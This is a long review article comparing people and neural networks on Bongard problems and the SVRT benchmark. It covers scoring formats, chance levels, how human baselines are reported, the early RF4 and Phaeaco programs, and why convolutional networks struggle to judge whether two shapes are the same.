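# Learning visual rules from a few examples: how people and neural networks compare

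## The task and how people and machines are scored on it

A Bongard problem is a visual puzzle made of twelve small black-and-white drawings, six on the left and six on the right. The drawings on the left all follow a rule, and those on the right break it or follow a contrasting rule. In the sixth puzzle of the original collection, each drawing on the left shows a triangle and each drawing on the right shows a quadrilateral. The solver sees only the drawings and must find what separates the two sides. The Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published the first hundred of these puzzles in 1967 as a challenge to computer vision, and researchers have since produced thousands more from line drawings and photographs.

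People have long done better than neural networks at these puzzles. It is hard to say whether they still do, because researchers set the puzzles in several forms, some much easier to pass by luck or by a shortcut than others. Human scores also vary. Two groups of people who tried the same 49 puzzles averaged 86% and 41%.

The triangle puzzle is easy, but it shows why the solver has to compare the two sets. "Closed outline" and "straight sides" don't solve it, because they describe the quadrilaterals as well as the triangles. The number of sides stands out only when the two sets are seen together. "Three sides", "three corners" and "fewer than four corners" all work as answers. Langenfeld, Beger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning* that Bongard had a particular solution in mind for each puzzle, but any rule that properly separates the two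 sets is correct.

The support set consists of positive examples, which are pictures that obey the rule, and negative examples, which are pictures that break it. Many tests add a query image, a new picture that the solver must label as obeying or breaking the rule. Learning a category from so few examples is known as few-shot learning. Nie, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *BONGARD-LOGO*, describe the Bongard set-up as "two-way six-shot", meaning two classes with six labelled examples of each. Theories that treat human learning as a search over possible rules address why a dozen pictures can be enough to single out one rule.

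### The networks that take the test

A neural network is a long sequence of simple arithmetic steps with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match known answers. A convolutional network, which is designed for pictures, slides small filters, often three pixels by three, over the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as an edge at a certain slant. The next layer slides its own filters over the results, so later layers draw on larger and larger patches of the image. The network eventually turns the picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector. *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems* (Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas, 2023) describes a simple way to classify a query image using these vectors. The method averages the vectors of the positive examples and those of the negative examples, then gives the query the label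 of the average nearer to its own vector. This works only if nearby vectors belong to pictures that are alike in the relevant respect. If the vectors mostly record size and position, for example, the method will fail on a rule about the number of sides.

An ordinary image classifier needs far more than six pictures of each class. Meta-learning addresses this by training on whole problems. The network works through thousands of them, each with its own support set and query images, and training adjusts the weights so that it labels the query correctly after processing the support set. Nie and colleagues tried several kinds of meta-learning. Metric-based methods learn feature vectors whose distances can be compared to find the right label. Memory-based methods process the labelled examples as a sequence and carry information forward to the query. Optimization-based methods fit a new small classifier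 to each support set. All of them get practice that no person has had, since the training set in *BONGARD-LOGO* held 9,300 problems. People bring a lifetime of visual experience, which *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) lists among the differences that a comparison has to make explicit.

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. It cuts the picture into pieces, turns them into the same sort of internal units as words, and passes them with the question to a language model, which writes the answer word by word. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls these models autoregressive and distinguishes them from dual encoders, which process the picture and the text separately and then score how well they match. An autoregressive model can put a rule into words, whereas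 a dual encoder can rank captions but not write them. Autoregressive models usually attempt a Bongard problem from written instructions alone, with no special training. Researchers can also replace the picture with symbolic input, which describes it in text or code.

### Four forms of the test

| Form | What the solver gets | What the solver must produce | Score from pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
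| Stating the rule | The twelve pictures | The rule in words | Close to zero |
| Choosing the rule | The twelve pictures and a list of rules | One rule from the list | 10% with 10 options, 1% with 100 |
| Sorting new images | The support set and a query image | A label, "obeys" or "breaks" | 50% |
| Sorting the given images | The rule and the pictures of the problem | A label for each picture | 50% per picture, 1 in 4,096 for all twelve |

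In Bongard's original problems, the solver has to state the rule. *A Review of Emerging Research Directions in Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2022) distinguishes tests that require a description from tests that require a classification, and by that division the other three forms are all classification. A solver with no list of answers to choose from is very unlikely to guess the rule, so a correct answer is good evidence that the solver either found the rule or remembered it. A model might remember it because Bongard's solutions are on the web, and the model could have trained on them.

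Someone has to judge whether a free answer is correct. In *Bongard in Wonderland*, Wüst, Woydt and colleagues (2024) had a language model compare each answer with Bongard's own solution. Two experts independently marked 696 of the answers and agreed with the model 91% of the time, so a difference of two or three problems between two solvers is weak evidence that one is better. The marking was also strict. In one of the worked examples given to the model, the correct solution is "circle" against "triangle", and "circle" against "non-circle" gets no credit, though it also separates the two sets.

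A person can also see the difference but be unable to put it into words. In Wüst and colleagues' study, fifteen of the twenty people gave the rule for triangles against quadrilaterals, but none got credit for problem 4, convex against concave shapes. Some of them may not have known the terms, which is roughly what Wüst and colleagues suspect.

Having solvers choose the rule from a list removes most of the difficulty of marking answers, but the score can then depend on the length of the list. Wüst and colleagues gave o1, an OpenAI model of late 2024, the complete list of a hundred rule pairs, and it picked the right one for 57 problems. With ten options, again including the correct one, it picked the right one for 91. Luck explains little of the increase, since a solver who knew 57 answers and guessed the rest from ten options would score about 61. Elimination is a more likely explanation,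 because most of the nine wrong rules on the shorter list are plainly about something else.

*BONGARD-RWR+* (Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) gives a starker example, using realistic generated images instead of drawings. The model InternVL2.5 chose the right rule 91% of the time from two options and 57% of the time from sixteen. But it placed new images on the correct side of the same kind of puzzle only 50% of the time, no better than chance. Choosing a rule from a short list is therefore poor evidence that the model can apply it.

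The shortest list has one proposed rule, and the solver answers yes or no. Guessing again gives 50%, but a solver who always says yes scores 100% on true rules and 0% on false ones, so the two scores are informative only together. Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested models on both true and false rules. Some models' scores differed between the two in a way that suggests they tend to agree or disagree regardless of the rule.

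Sorting new images is the test format that suits most neural networks, because it requires no words and a program can mark the answers. A score well above 50% shows that the solver has learned something that correlates with the rule, but not necessarily the rule itself. Funke and colleagues trained a convolutional network to distinguish drawings that contain a closed outline from drawings that do not. On new drawings of the same kind, it scored 99.95%, against 88.39% for people. When they changed the width or colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell to chance or close to it on several of the new sets. A second network, which had access only to patches of 33 by 33 pixels and so could not trace a whole outline, still reached close to 90%. The end of a line at a short edge was often enough to identify an open outline. These networks learned from a large training set, not from six examples,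 but in any test that collects only labels, a solver could likewise score well without learning the rule.

Some researchers show two query images at once, one from each side. A solver who guesses at random for each image separately gets both right a quarter of the time, but this rises to half if the solver always puts them on opposite sides. Pawlonka and colleagues found models that put both images on the same side, although the instructions ruled this out, so the appropriate chance level depends on whether the solver follows the instructions.

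When the task is to sort the given images, the solver doesn't have to discover the rule. Wüst and colleagues told each model the two contrasting concepts, then asked about the twelve drawings one at a time, and counted a problem as solved only if all twelve labels were right. Success shows that the solver can see the property, but not whether it would have found the rule unaided. Langenfeld and colleagues use a variant in which the solver gets the rule and five pictures from each side and must label the remaining pair.

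This form is most useful alongside the others, because a solver that can state a rule may still fail to apply it to the drawings it came from. Of the 44 problems for which o1 stated the rule in at least two of three attempts, it also sorted the drawings correctly and listed the right rule among its hypotheses for only 14. Langenfeld and colleagues note more generally that a model may give "spirals versus non-spirals" as its rule but rely on some other cue in practice.

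### Luck in small samples

Sorting new images has a further weakness when the solvers are people, because people do not answer thousands of questions. Suppose that someone guesses on 20 yes/no questions. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, equally likely patterns of right and wrong answers, and the number with 14 or more right is

C(20,14) + C(20,15) + … + C(20,20) = 60,460,

where C(20,k) counts the ways to choose which k answers are right. The probability is 60,460 / 1,048,576, or about 5.8%. One person's 70% is thus weak evidence that the person understood anything. If twelve people all guess, the chance that at least one of them reaches 14 is about 51%.

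The opposite error also occurs. A person who would get 85% right in the long run scores 14 or lower in about 7% of such tests.

These sizes are realistic. Nie and colleagues tested twelve people on 20 problems from each of their test sets. That gives 240 answers per test set, and guessing would almost never get 70% of that many right. But averaging removes only the effect of luck. If the twelve people or their instructions were unusual, the average would be precise but wouldn't show how well people usually do.

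### What a human baseline has to state

A human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the same problems under stated conditions. Papers often omit the conditions. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced tests of visual question answering and found that 52 had no human score. More than a quarter gave a score without the number of people tested, and one paper mentioned a time limit.

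Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations in chemistry and biology, overlap heavily in what they require. Put together and fitted to Bongard problems, a fair baseline reports:

- how many people took part, how the researchers recruited them, what relevant background they had, and how many dropped out or were left out;
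- what instructions and practice they had, and whether the machine had the same;
- how long they could look, and how soon they could give up;
- what they earned, and for what;
- whether people and machines faced the same problems, answer format and marking;
- how far individuals differed, and whether the headline figure is the average or the best person.

People's scores on the same problems differed widely between two studies. Wüst and colleagues tested twenty participants from Prolific, a website where people do paid studies, who solved an average of 20 of the 49 problems numbered 2 to 50. Five university students whom Stefan Depeweg and colleagues had tested in a laboratory averaged 42. The weakest student solved 40 and the strongest online participant 31. The students could not skip a problem until two minutes had passed. The online participants could skip at once and gave up after 49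 seconds on average, in sessions of about half an hour for 33 problems. They could earn a bonus for correct solutions, but Wüst and colleagues still suspect that some of them were trying to save time. Nobody can tell from these two studies how much of the difference comes from the people and how much from the time they spent on each problem.

Practice and instructions both matter when comparing scores, though practice is easy to overlook. Bongard arranged his puzzles so that ideas build up from one to the next, and the online participants saw them in that order. The models were given each puzzle in isolation, but had three attempts at it. In Nie and colleagues' study, the instructions took 30 to 60 minutes to absorb. The researchers divided the twelve participants into "experts", who took the trouble to follow the instructions, and "amateurs", based on how long they spent on the instructions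 and the tasks. On puzzles about abstract properties such as convexity, the experts averaged 90.7% and the amateurs 71.0%, so quoting either figure alone would be selective.

Whether people or models score higher can depend on how long people have to look at the picture. Kang and colleagues tested people on 960 two-option questions about pictures under controlled conditions. People who saw a picture for 80 milliseconds before reading the question were right 66.9% of the time, and 13 of the 20 models tested did better. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81.0% of the time, and only six models did better. On one of the ten benchmarks, the viewing conditions shifted human accuracy by 24 points. None of the questions were Bongard problems, but short viewing times presumably reduce people's accuracy at least as much on a puzzle that requires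 comparing twelve drawings.

People's and machines' answers should also be marked the same way, but often they are not. Małkiński and colleagues had expert annotators mark the rules people wrote and a panel of four AI models mark the rules AI models wrote. Their thirty human participants solved an average of 39.2 of 60 puzzles, but individual scores ranged from 23 (38%) to 59 (98%), so "human performance" could mean almost any score in that range.

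In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) distinguish human-level performance, which means getting as many answers right as people do, from human-like performance, which also means making similar errors and being unsure about similar things. A single average human score, even a well-documented one, can be used to test only claims of human-level performance.

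Whether a system outperforms people often depends on whether it is compared with the average participant or the best ones. On Bongard's problems 2 to 100, the Prolific participants in Wüst and colleagues' study solved about 47 on average. The top five averaged about 63, and the best solved 68. Langenfeld and colleagues' system solved 51, which is more than the average participant but well below the top five.

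## 1967 to 2006: Bongard's hundred puzzles and the first programs to attempt them

Mikhail Bongard (1924–1971) studied physics at the University of Moscow and in 1958 began using computers to study pattern recognition. According to the biography *Mikhail Moiseevich Bongard*, he and his colleagues wrote two trainable programs for recognition and classification, "Arithmetic" and "Geometry", between 1959 and 1961. His book *The Problem of Recognition* came out in Moscow in 1967, and in English as *Pattern Recognition* in 1970. The hundred puzzles are in the book's appendix.

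Bongard thought that his puzzles captured the core of the problem of perception and that the standard methods of machine pattern recognition were bound to fail on them, as Linhares (2000) recounts in *A glimpse at the metaphysics of Bongard problems*. One of those methods treats a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel, with 1 for black and 0 for white. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and assigns the picture to one class if the total is positive and to the other if it is negative. Geometrically, each picture is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel, and the method looks for a flat boundary, called a hyperplane, between the two classes. The classes in Bongard's puzzles are too intermingled for such a boundary to separate them.

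A hyperplane can handle some of the puzzles. In puzzle 8, the positive examples have a figure on the right of the frame and the negative examples have one on the left. Positive weights for pixels right of centre and negative weights for those left of centre will separate them. Puzzle 23, one figure against two, is different. Take two neighbouring pixels, a and b, and two more neighbours, c and d, far away from them. Blackening a and b makes one figure, and so does blackening c and d. Blackening a and c makes two figures, and so does blackening b and d. Write w for the weights and k for the constant. The totals for the two one-figure pictures add up to

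w(a) + w(b) + w(c) + w(d) + 2k,

and the totals for the two two-figure pictures add up to exactly the same number. Both one-figure totals therefore can't be positive while both two-figure totals are negative, whatever the weights. Bongard found a similar fault in the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's early neural network. Networks with several layers escape this particular argument, because their earlier layers can respond to combinations of pixels before the final sum.

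### How the puzzles build on one another

The opening puzzles introduce simple properties, such as large versus small in puzzle 2 and outlined versus filled in puzzle 3. Later ones reuse an idea in a new form, which Foundalis calls priming in *Phaeaco* (2006). Puzzle 18 separates shapes that have a narrow neck from shapes that don't. In puzzle 19 every shape has a neck, which is horizontal in the positive examples and vertical in the negative ones. Puzzle 20 adds two dots, which lie on the same side of the neck or on different sides.

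In some puzzles, the shared idea is harder to recognize. The plant-like drawings in puzzle 70 have one level of branching in the positive examples and up to two in the negative ones. Puzzle 71 looks nothing like it, but the solver again has to count levels, because it contrasts figures nested three deep with figures nested two deep. Puzzle 75 depends on the relation between two figures, with a triangle on the concave side of an arc in the positive examples and on the convex side in the negative ones. Puzzles 85, 88 and 89 all contrast three with five, but the solver has to count lines in puzzle 85, ovals in 88 and groups of ovals in 89.

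### Hofstadter's design

The puzzles became widely known through *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) by Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist. He added 56 puzzles of his own and sketched a program that might solve such problems. Hodges (2026) summarises the sketch in *Bongard Problems*. A preprocessing stage would detect features such as line segments and curves, and combine them into elementary shapes like circles. The program would then search for higher-level descriptions, such as "to the right of" or "evenly spaced". It would also make descriptions of descriptions, by looking for regularities in how it had described the separate pictures.

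Puzzle 56 shows why a solver might need that last step. In some of the positive examples all the figures are outlined, and in others all are filled. Neither "all outlined" nor "all filled" fits all six pictures, but both descriptions have the same form, "all the same texture". That is the rule, since each negative example mixes the two textures.

Hofstadter also wanted to link the program's concepts in a network, so that a description that didn't quite fit could "slip" to a related one. A promising idea from one picture would then change how the program described the others. Puzzle 10 needs something like this slippage. Its rule is triangles against quadrilaterals, but many of the sides are zigzags or curves, so a program that required three straight sides would never find a triangle. Hofstadter never built the program, which Linhares attributes to the size of the task and the technology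 of the time.

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, turned this feature of the design into a general criticism of artificial intelligence research. Many programs of the time started from descriptions written by hand, and one of their examples was BACON, which modelled scientific discovery. They argued that such programs distort human thought because they skip the work of deciding which facts about a situation matter. They also rejected the defence that a separate module could supply the descriptions later, saying that no such module is possible "even in principle" because what a person perceives depends on what they are trying to work out. Many researchers on analogy disagreed and continued to study the matching of finished descriptions as a separate step.

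### RF4 and ready-made descriptions

In the early 1970s, V. V. Maksimov, a student of Bongard's, had already written a program that started from pixels. It applied simple operations to each picture, such as filling in an outline, and applied them again to the results, until some measurement gave one result for every positive example and the opposite result for every negative one. His computer had about 64 kilobytes of memory, so he removed parts of the program that he judged irrelevant to the puzzle at hand. He tested it on 48 puzzles he designed himself, not on Bongard's.

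In 1993, Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano of the Japanese telephone company NTT made the first published attempt at the original hundred puzzles. Their program, RF4, was a general method for finding a logical formula that is true of one set of examples and false of another. It combined short formulas into longer ones and dropped unpromising ones along the way. Saito and Nakano reported that it solved 41 of the hundred puzzles, each within a few seconds.

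RF4 never processed a picture. Its users typed in a description of each drawing, listing its polygons, circles and line segments with their coordinates, texture and other properties. In puzzle 38, each drawing contains a triangle and a circle, and the triangle is the larger of the two in the positive examples. Linhares gives RF4's solution:

for every box B there are x₁ and x₂ in B such that shape(x₁) = polygon ∧ shape(x₂) = oval ∧ size(x₁) > size(x₂) ⇒ class 1.

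In words, a picture belongs to the first class if it contains a polygon larger than an oval. The search had to find that size mattered and that the polygon's size had to be compared with the oval's. But a person had already divided the drawing into two objects, named their shapes and supplied their sizes.

Linhares used Bongard's own puzzles to argue that no fixed division of this kind can work for all of them. Suppose that a perception module turns each picture X into a description P(X), without access to the other eleven pictures. Three lines that meet at their ends have to count as one triangle in puzzle 6, but as three objects in puzzle 85, which contrasts three lines with five. A line that crosses another is still one line in puzzle 85, but in puzzle 87 the crossing cuts it into separate segments. The description must therefore be P(X, S), where S is the rest of the puzzle. A module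 that has to compare pictures before it can describe any of them is already solving much of the puzzle.

Linhares argues that it would not be enough for the module to describe the triangle as a triangle and also list "threeness" among its properties. A triangle can equally be divided into two objects, say a bent line and a straight one, and he argues that nobody could list every such division in advance. He also doubts that any finite vocabulary would suffice. The blobs in puzzles 19 and 20, for example, would be very hard to describe over the telephone to someone who didn't know the solution.

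This is a strong argument against descriptions that commit to particular objects and discard everything else. It doesn't rule out all fixed descriptions, because the grid of pixels is one and it works for every puzzle. A list of the exact position of every line would also keep enough information to recover either "one triangle" or "three lines". Foundalis accepts this for simple figures but thinks it fails for irregular ones. A full logical description of a blob with a neck would be too long for a program like RF4 to search, and a short one that mentions "two bulges" would give away part of the answer. So RF4's 41 solutions are evidence that a program could search for rules, but only after people had done an unknown share of the perceiving. Saito and Nakano's papers don't list which 41 puzzles it solved, which makes that share harder to judge.

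### Phaeaco

Harry Foundalis, a doctoral student of Hofstadter's, wrote Phaeaco, a program that had to identify the features of each drawing itself from a grid of 100 by 100 pixels. One part of the program extracted features such as lines, curves and areas. A second part began building descriptions before the first had finished, and could adjust some of the first part's settings. Small pieces of code competed for computing time to extend these descriptions, and a long-term memory stored concepts the program had learned.

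Phaeaco began a puzzle by processing all twelve drawings at once and summarising each side statistically. For puzzle 2, which contrasts large figures with small ones, it computed the average and spread of the six areas on each side. The two sides differed significantly, so the program considered a rule about area. It then checked that every figure in the positive examples was larger than the largest in the negative ones, and would have dropped the idea if a single drawing had failed. If comparing the two sides produced no ideas, it examined the drawings one by one for new ones.

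The program solved 15 of Bongard's hundred puzzles at least some of the time. Foundalis ran it 100 times on each and gave the same puzzles to students.

| Puzzle | Rule | Students who solved it | Phaeaco's successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Outlined against filled | 28 of 28 (100%) | 99% |
| 85 | Three lines against five | 27 of 30 (90%) | 94% |
| 8 | On the right against on the left | 24 of 31 (77%) | 23% |
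| 56 | Same texture throughout against mixed | 22 of 31 (71%) | 19% |
| 11 | Elongated against not elongated | 15 of 31 (48%) | 83% |
| 22 | Similar areas against very different areas | 11 of 30 (37%) | 13% |
| 4 | Convex against concave | 5 of 31 (16%) | 20% |

Foundalis describes Phaeaco as "faring nearly as well as humans in the puzzles it manages to solve". Adding up the success rates for all fifteen of these puzzles gives an average of 9.4 solved per run for Phaeaco and 11.6 for the students, so "nearly" slightly overstates the result. The comparison also covers only puzzles that suited the program. Its average for the whole collection was still 9.4 puzzles per run, because it solved none of the others.

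Comparing Phaeaco's 15 with RF4's 41 would be misleading, because a person had done part of the work for RF4. Foundalis gives the extreme example of a table of a hundred stored answers, which "solves" every puzzle if a person looks at the drawings and types in the right number. After he extended Phaeaco to handle puzzle 56, it also solved puzzles 22 and 39 without any further code. This is better evidence that Phaeaco was doing something general, though he says it happened only once.

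Phaeaco failed largely at what Hofstadter had treated as the hard part in his design. In puzzle 7, the figures are taller than they are wide in the positive examples and wider than they are tall in the negative ones. Phaeaco could reduce the complicated figures to an elongated shape and find its direction, but it couldn't apply the same procedure to the plain ellipses and rectangles in the other drawings. It also had no way to ignore irrelevant figures, such as the squares in puzzle 37. Foundalis thought that extensions within the same architecture would make most of the puzzles solvable, but the results up to 2006 offer only modest support for this.

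### What Foundalis found about people

The students were 31 undergraduates at Indiana University, none of them studying mathematics, physics, computer science or a related subject. Each had an hour and earned ten cents per correct answer. When they had an idea, they pressed a key, which hid the drawings, and typed the rule. Foundalis changed Bongard's order to reduce priming, although puzzles 18, 19 and 20 still followed one another.

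His results for the hundred puzzles add up to 1,495 correct answers in 2,560 attempts, or 58%. Each student solved about 48 puzzles on average. This is close to the average for the online participants whom Wüst and colleagues tested almost twenty years later, although the students attempted only about 83 puzzles each.

The puzzles varied widely in difficulty. All 31 students solved puzzle 47, a triangle inside a circle against a circle inside a triangle, and 26 of the 30 who tried it solved puzzle 75, with its triangle and arc. Only 10 of 22 solved puzzle 19, even though they had just seen the puzzle about necks, and nobody solved puzzles 28, 68, 73 or 82. The rates for puzzles late in the session are probably too high, because only the faster students reached them. For example, Foundalis noticed that students who solved puzzle 98, triangles against quadrilaterals on a patterned background,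 took 12 seconds on average, while those who solved the much plainer puzzle 6, early in the session, took 19.

### Do the puzzles measure "pure" intelligence?

Hofstadter wrote that skill at these puzzles "lies very close to the core of 'pure' intelligence", if such a thing exists. Foundalis, in *Research on the Bongard Problems*, calls them a gateway to principles as fundamental to cognitive science as Newton's laws are to physics. One objection is that the drawings allow many answers besides Bongard's own. Suppose a solver considers a million properties, each with an independent, even chance of holding for any given drawing. The chance that a property holds for all six positive examples and none of the six negative ones is 1 in 2^12, or 1 in 4,096, so about 244 of the million would separate the two sides by accident. Real properties don't fit these assumptions, but several rules will often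 work.

Foundalis's students rarely typed a rule other than the expected one. Of the 1,065 failed attempts, 845 ended with no answer and only 220 with a wrong one. When students did give a rule, it was correct 87% of the time, partly because the marking was lenient. Of the 26 students who solved puzzle 6, only ten used the word "triangle", and most of the others mentioned three sides. Foundalis also discarded some answers from students who had misunderstood what counted as a rule. Even so, people had more trouble finding any rule than choosing the intended one.

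The objection is stronger for machines, because what is obvious to people may not be obvious to them. The usual answer to puzzle 21 is that each positive example contains a small figure and no negative example does. In 4% of its runs, Phaeaco instead reported that the figures in the negative examples all had the same area. Foundalis thought this was an error until he checked and found that those figures were indeed all about the same size, unlike the figures in the positive examples. A marker who had only Bongard's answer would have marked it wrong. This is a reason to accept any rule that works, but it does little to weaken the idea that finding one takes intelligence.

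The word "pure" is harder to defend, because experience clearly matters. Puzzle 100 contrasts the letter A with the Cyrillic letter Б in various shapes. All 14 students who reached it solved it, in five seconds on average, reading the Б as a "b". A geometrical definition of the letters would not have helped them much. Only one student in 15 solved puzzle 64, in which an oval points towards a cross or a circle. Linhares suggests that a sonar operator, used to seeing ovals as submarines, would find it easy.

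Schooling probably matters as well. Foundalis describes a study by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues of the Mundurukú, an indigenous people of the Amazon, who had to pick the odd one out of six geometrical figures. This task requires the same sort of comparison as a Bongard problem. Mundurukú adults and children without schooling did about as well as American six-year-olds, and only American adults, who had been to school, did significantly better.

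## 2011 to 2026: what image classifiers fail to learn about shape and sameness

Bongard drew twelve pictures for each puzzle, far too few to train an ordinary image classifier. *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test* (Fleuret, Li and colleagues, 2011) replaced the fixed drawings with programs that generate as many pictures as a learner needs. Its Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test (SVRT) has 23 problems, each with a rule that separates positive from negative examples. The learner has to sort new images but doesn't have to state the rule.

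The pictures show black outlines of random closed shapes on a white background. In problem 4, a small shape lies inside a large one in the positive examples and outside it in the negative ones. In problem 9, the largest of three shapes is either between the other two or at one end. Problem 1 contrasts two identical shapes with two different ones. The program draws new shapes for every picture, so no single shape reveals the answer, and knowing what cars or cats look like doesn't help people.

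### How people and machines learned the 23 rules

Twenty students at Johns Hopkins University tried all 23 problems in a one-hour session. They saw one picture at a time, pressed a key to sort it and learned at once whether they were right. The pictures they had already sorted stayed on the screen in the correct groups. A student passed a problem by sorting seven pictures in a row correctly, and failed after 35 pictures without such a run. The students succeeded in 397 of 460 attempts (86%). In those attempts, they saw an average of 6.3 pictures before the successful run began.

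Someone who guesses every time has about an 11% chance of getting seven right in a row within 35 answers, so luck explains few of these successes. But a student who got only 80% of answers right would still pass about 89% of the time.

The better of the two machine methods, boosting, chose 1,000 simple tests and combined their votes. Each test compared a threshold with a measurement that the researchers had designed by hand, such as the number of black pixels in a certain rectangle. Neither method was a neural network. Averaged over the 23 problems, boosting's error rate was 48% after 10 training pictures per category, 34% after 100, 23% after 1,000 and 16% after 10,000. Seven problems still had error rates above 25% after 10,000. In problem 21, one shape is a moved, resized and rotated copy of the other. Thirteen of the twenty students learned this rule, but boosting was still at chance.

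These figures compare machines' error rates with people's pass rates, which makes the people look better than they should. A classifier with an error rate below 20% would usually have passed by the students' standard, and boosting got below 20% on 14 problems. The students and boosting differed much more clearly in how many pictures they needed. When trained on about as many pictures as the students saw, boosting did about as well as guessing.

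Some of the machine's successes also came from shortcuts. Fleuret and colleagues found that a single measurement of how widely the black pixels were spread could classify the images in problem 8, which is partly about one shape being inside another, with a 9% error rate. In problem 16, three shapes are either mirrored or shifted to the other half of the picture. Nine of the twenty students failed it, whereas boosting had an error rate below 4% with 100 examples per category.

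Boosting owed that result to the Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a picture repeats at different spacings and angles. The same measurements help with identical shapes. Suppose that a picture contains a shape and an exact copy displaced by d. If S(f) is the transform of the single shape at frequency f, the strength of that frequency in the whole picture is

2 |S(f)| |cos(π f·d)|.

The cosine falls to zero at regular intervals, so the transformed picture of two identical shapes has evenly spaced dark stripes that reveal their sameness, whatever the shape. On problem 1, boosting had an error rate of 43% with pixel counts alone, 13% with edge measurements added, and under 2% with the Fourier measurements as well. A resized or rotated copy doesn't produce these stripes, which fits boosting's poor results on problems 19 and 21.

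### Why sameness is hard for a convolutional network

A filter in a convolutional network responds to a fixed local pattern. This works well for recognizing triangles, which have corners and straight edges. But any shape can be half of a matching pair, so matching pairs share no local pattern. The network has to compare two regions that may be far apart, and small filters can combine information from distant regions only in the later layers. A network with several layers can compute such a comparison in principle, but it is hard to learn one that works wherever the shapes are.

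Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of deep learning for visual relational concepts*, review a decade of attempts, including their own. They had trained GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, separately on 20 of the SVRT problems. It scored 91% to 100% on problems about position, such as inside or outside. On nine of the eleven problems that involve comparing shapes, it scored 50% or 51%. The other two contained cues that let the network classify the images without comparing shapes.

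Ricci, Kim and Serre (2018), in *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks*, tested whether choosing a better network would remove the difference. They trained nine small networks, with two, four or six convolutional layers, on every problem. The best network for each problem averaged about 97% on the spatial-relation problems and 67% on the same-different ones, even with a million training pictures. Larger networks did significantly better on the same-different problems, but size mattered little on the spatial ones, where the best and worst networks were less than ten points apart.

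The SVRT problems differ in much more than their rules, so Ricci and colleagues also designed a test that used the same pictures for both kinds of rule. Each picture contained small square patterns of black and white cells. One task was to decide whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other, and the second was to decide whether any two patterns were identical. The researchers trained the network ten times for each setting, each time from different random starting weights and with 20 million pictures.

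Every run on the spatial task quickly approached 100% accuracy. On the same-different task, more than half of the runs never rose above chance once the picture was more than 60 pixels wide. Adding patterns to a picture also lowered the final accuracy. Networks with twice as many filters or layers more often failed to learn the task, but were generally more accurate when they did learn it.

Larger patterns did no harm. There are 512 possible patterns of three by three cells and about 563 trillion of seven by seven, so the network can't have been memorizing individual patterns. Ricci and colleagues suggest that it learned "subtraction templates" instead. Write x(p) for the brightness of pixel p and w(p) for a weight. A template for the displacement d computes

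Σ w(p) [x(p) − x(p + d)],

summed over the pixels of one pattern. If an identical pattern lies exactly d away, every bracket is zero and so is the total, whatever the pattern. Different patterns usually give some other number. But the template is useless for a pair at any other displacement, so the network needs a new one for each.

This would explain why the size of the picture mattered so much. Two patterns of four by four cells can be separated by about 2,800 different displacements in a picture 30 pixels wide, and by about 125,000 in one 180 pixels wide. Ricci and colleagues call this growth exponential, but for two patterns the number grows roughly with the square of the width. A network that has to learn each displacement separately would still have far more to learn in the larger picture.

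Stabinger and colleagues point out that this test is flawed because different patterns usually contain different numbers of black cells. If each cell is black or white with equal probability, two random four-by-four patterns have the same number of black cells only 14% of the time. A network that compared only the totals would therefore be right about 93% of the time, so the successes on small pictures are weak evidence that the network compared patterns cell by cell. The failures on large pictures are more striking because the network didn't learn even this shortcut.

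In a longer version of the work, Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre gave a network the two patterns as separate images. The network passed both through the same filters and compared the results. Stabinger and colleagues report that it learned sameness as easily as position, whatever the size of the original picture. The hard part therefore seems to be picking out the two objects rather than comparing them. Stabinger and colleagues conclude that networks need some form of attention, meaning a way to select parts of the picture and relate them.

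People also find problems that involve comparing shapes harder than the others. The students failed 23% of their attempts at the eleven shape-comparison problems, which account for 50 of their 63 failures, and 5% of their attempts at the others, though Stabinger and colleagues see no clear difference in the human results. Four very hard problems account for most of this difference, and two of those also require comparing distances. Still, *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* found that people's brain activity differed between sameness and spatial tasks. It attributes this to greater use of working memory and attention when people judge sameness.

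### Deeper networks and unfamiliar pictures

Many researchers took the 2018 results to mean that networks without feedback connections can't learn sameness. Funke and colleagues disputed this using ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. After further training on 28,000 pictures per problem, it scored above 90% on all 23 problems. Depth seems to matter. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that ResNets score above 99% on problem 1, while the much shallower AlexNet stays at chance.

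The table compares these networks with the earlier results. The machine figures are percentages of new images sorted correctly.

| Problem and rule | Students who learned it | Boosting, 10,000 pictures per category | Best small network, 1 million pictures | ResNet-50, 100 pictures | ResNet-50, 28,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: small shape inside or outside | 20 of 20 | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
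| 9: largest shape in the middle or at one end | 17 of 20 | 68% | 89% | 81% | 96% |
| 1: identical or different | 19 of 20 | 98% | 62% | 59% | 100% |
| 19: identical except for size, or different | 19 of 20 | 61% | 60% | 54% | 99% |
| 20: mirror images or not | 19 of 20 | 70% | 56% | 52% | 93% |
| 21: identical except for size and rotation, or different | 13 of 20 | 50% | 59% | 51% | 99% |

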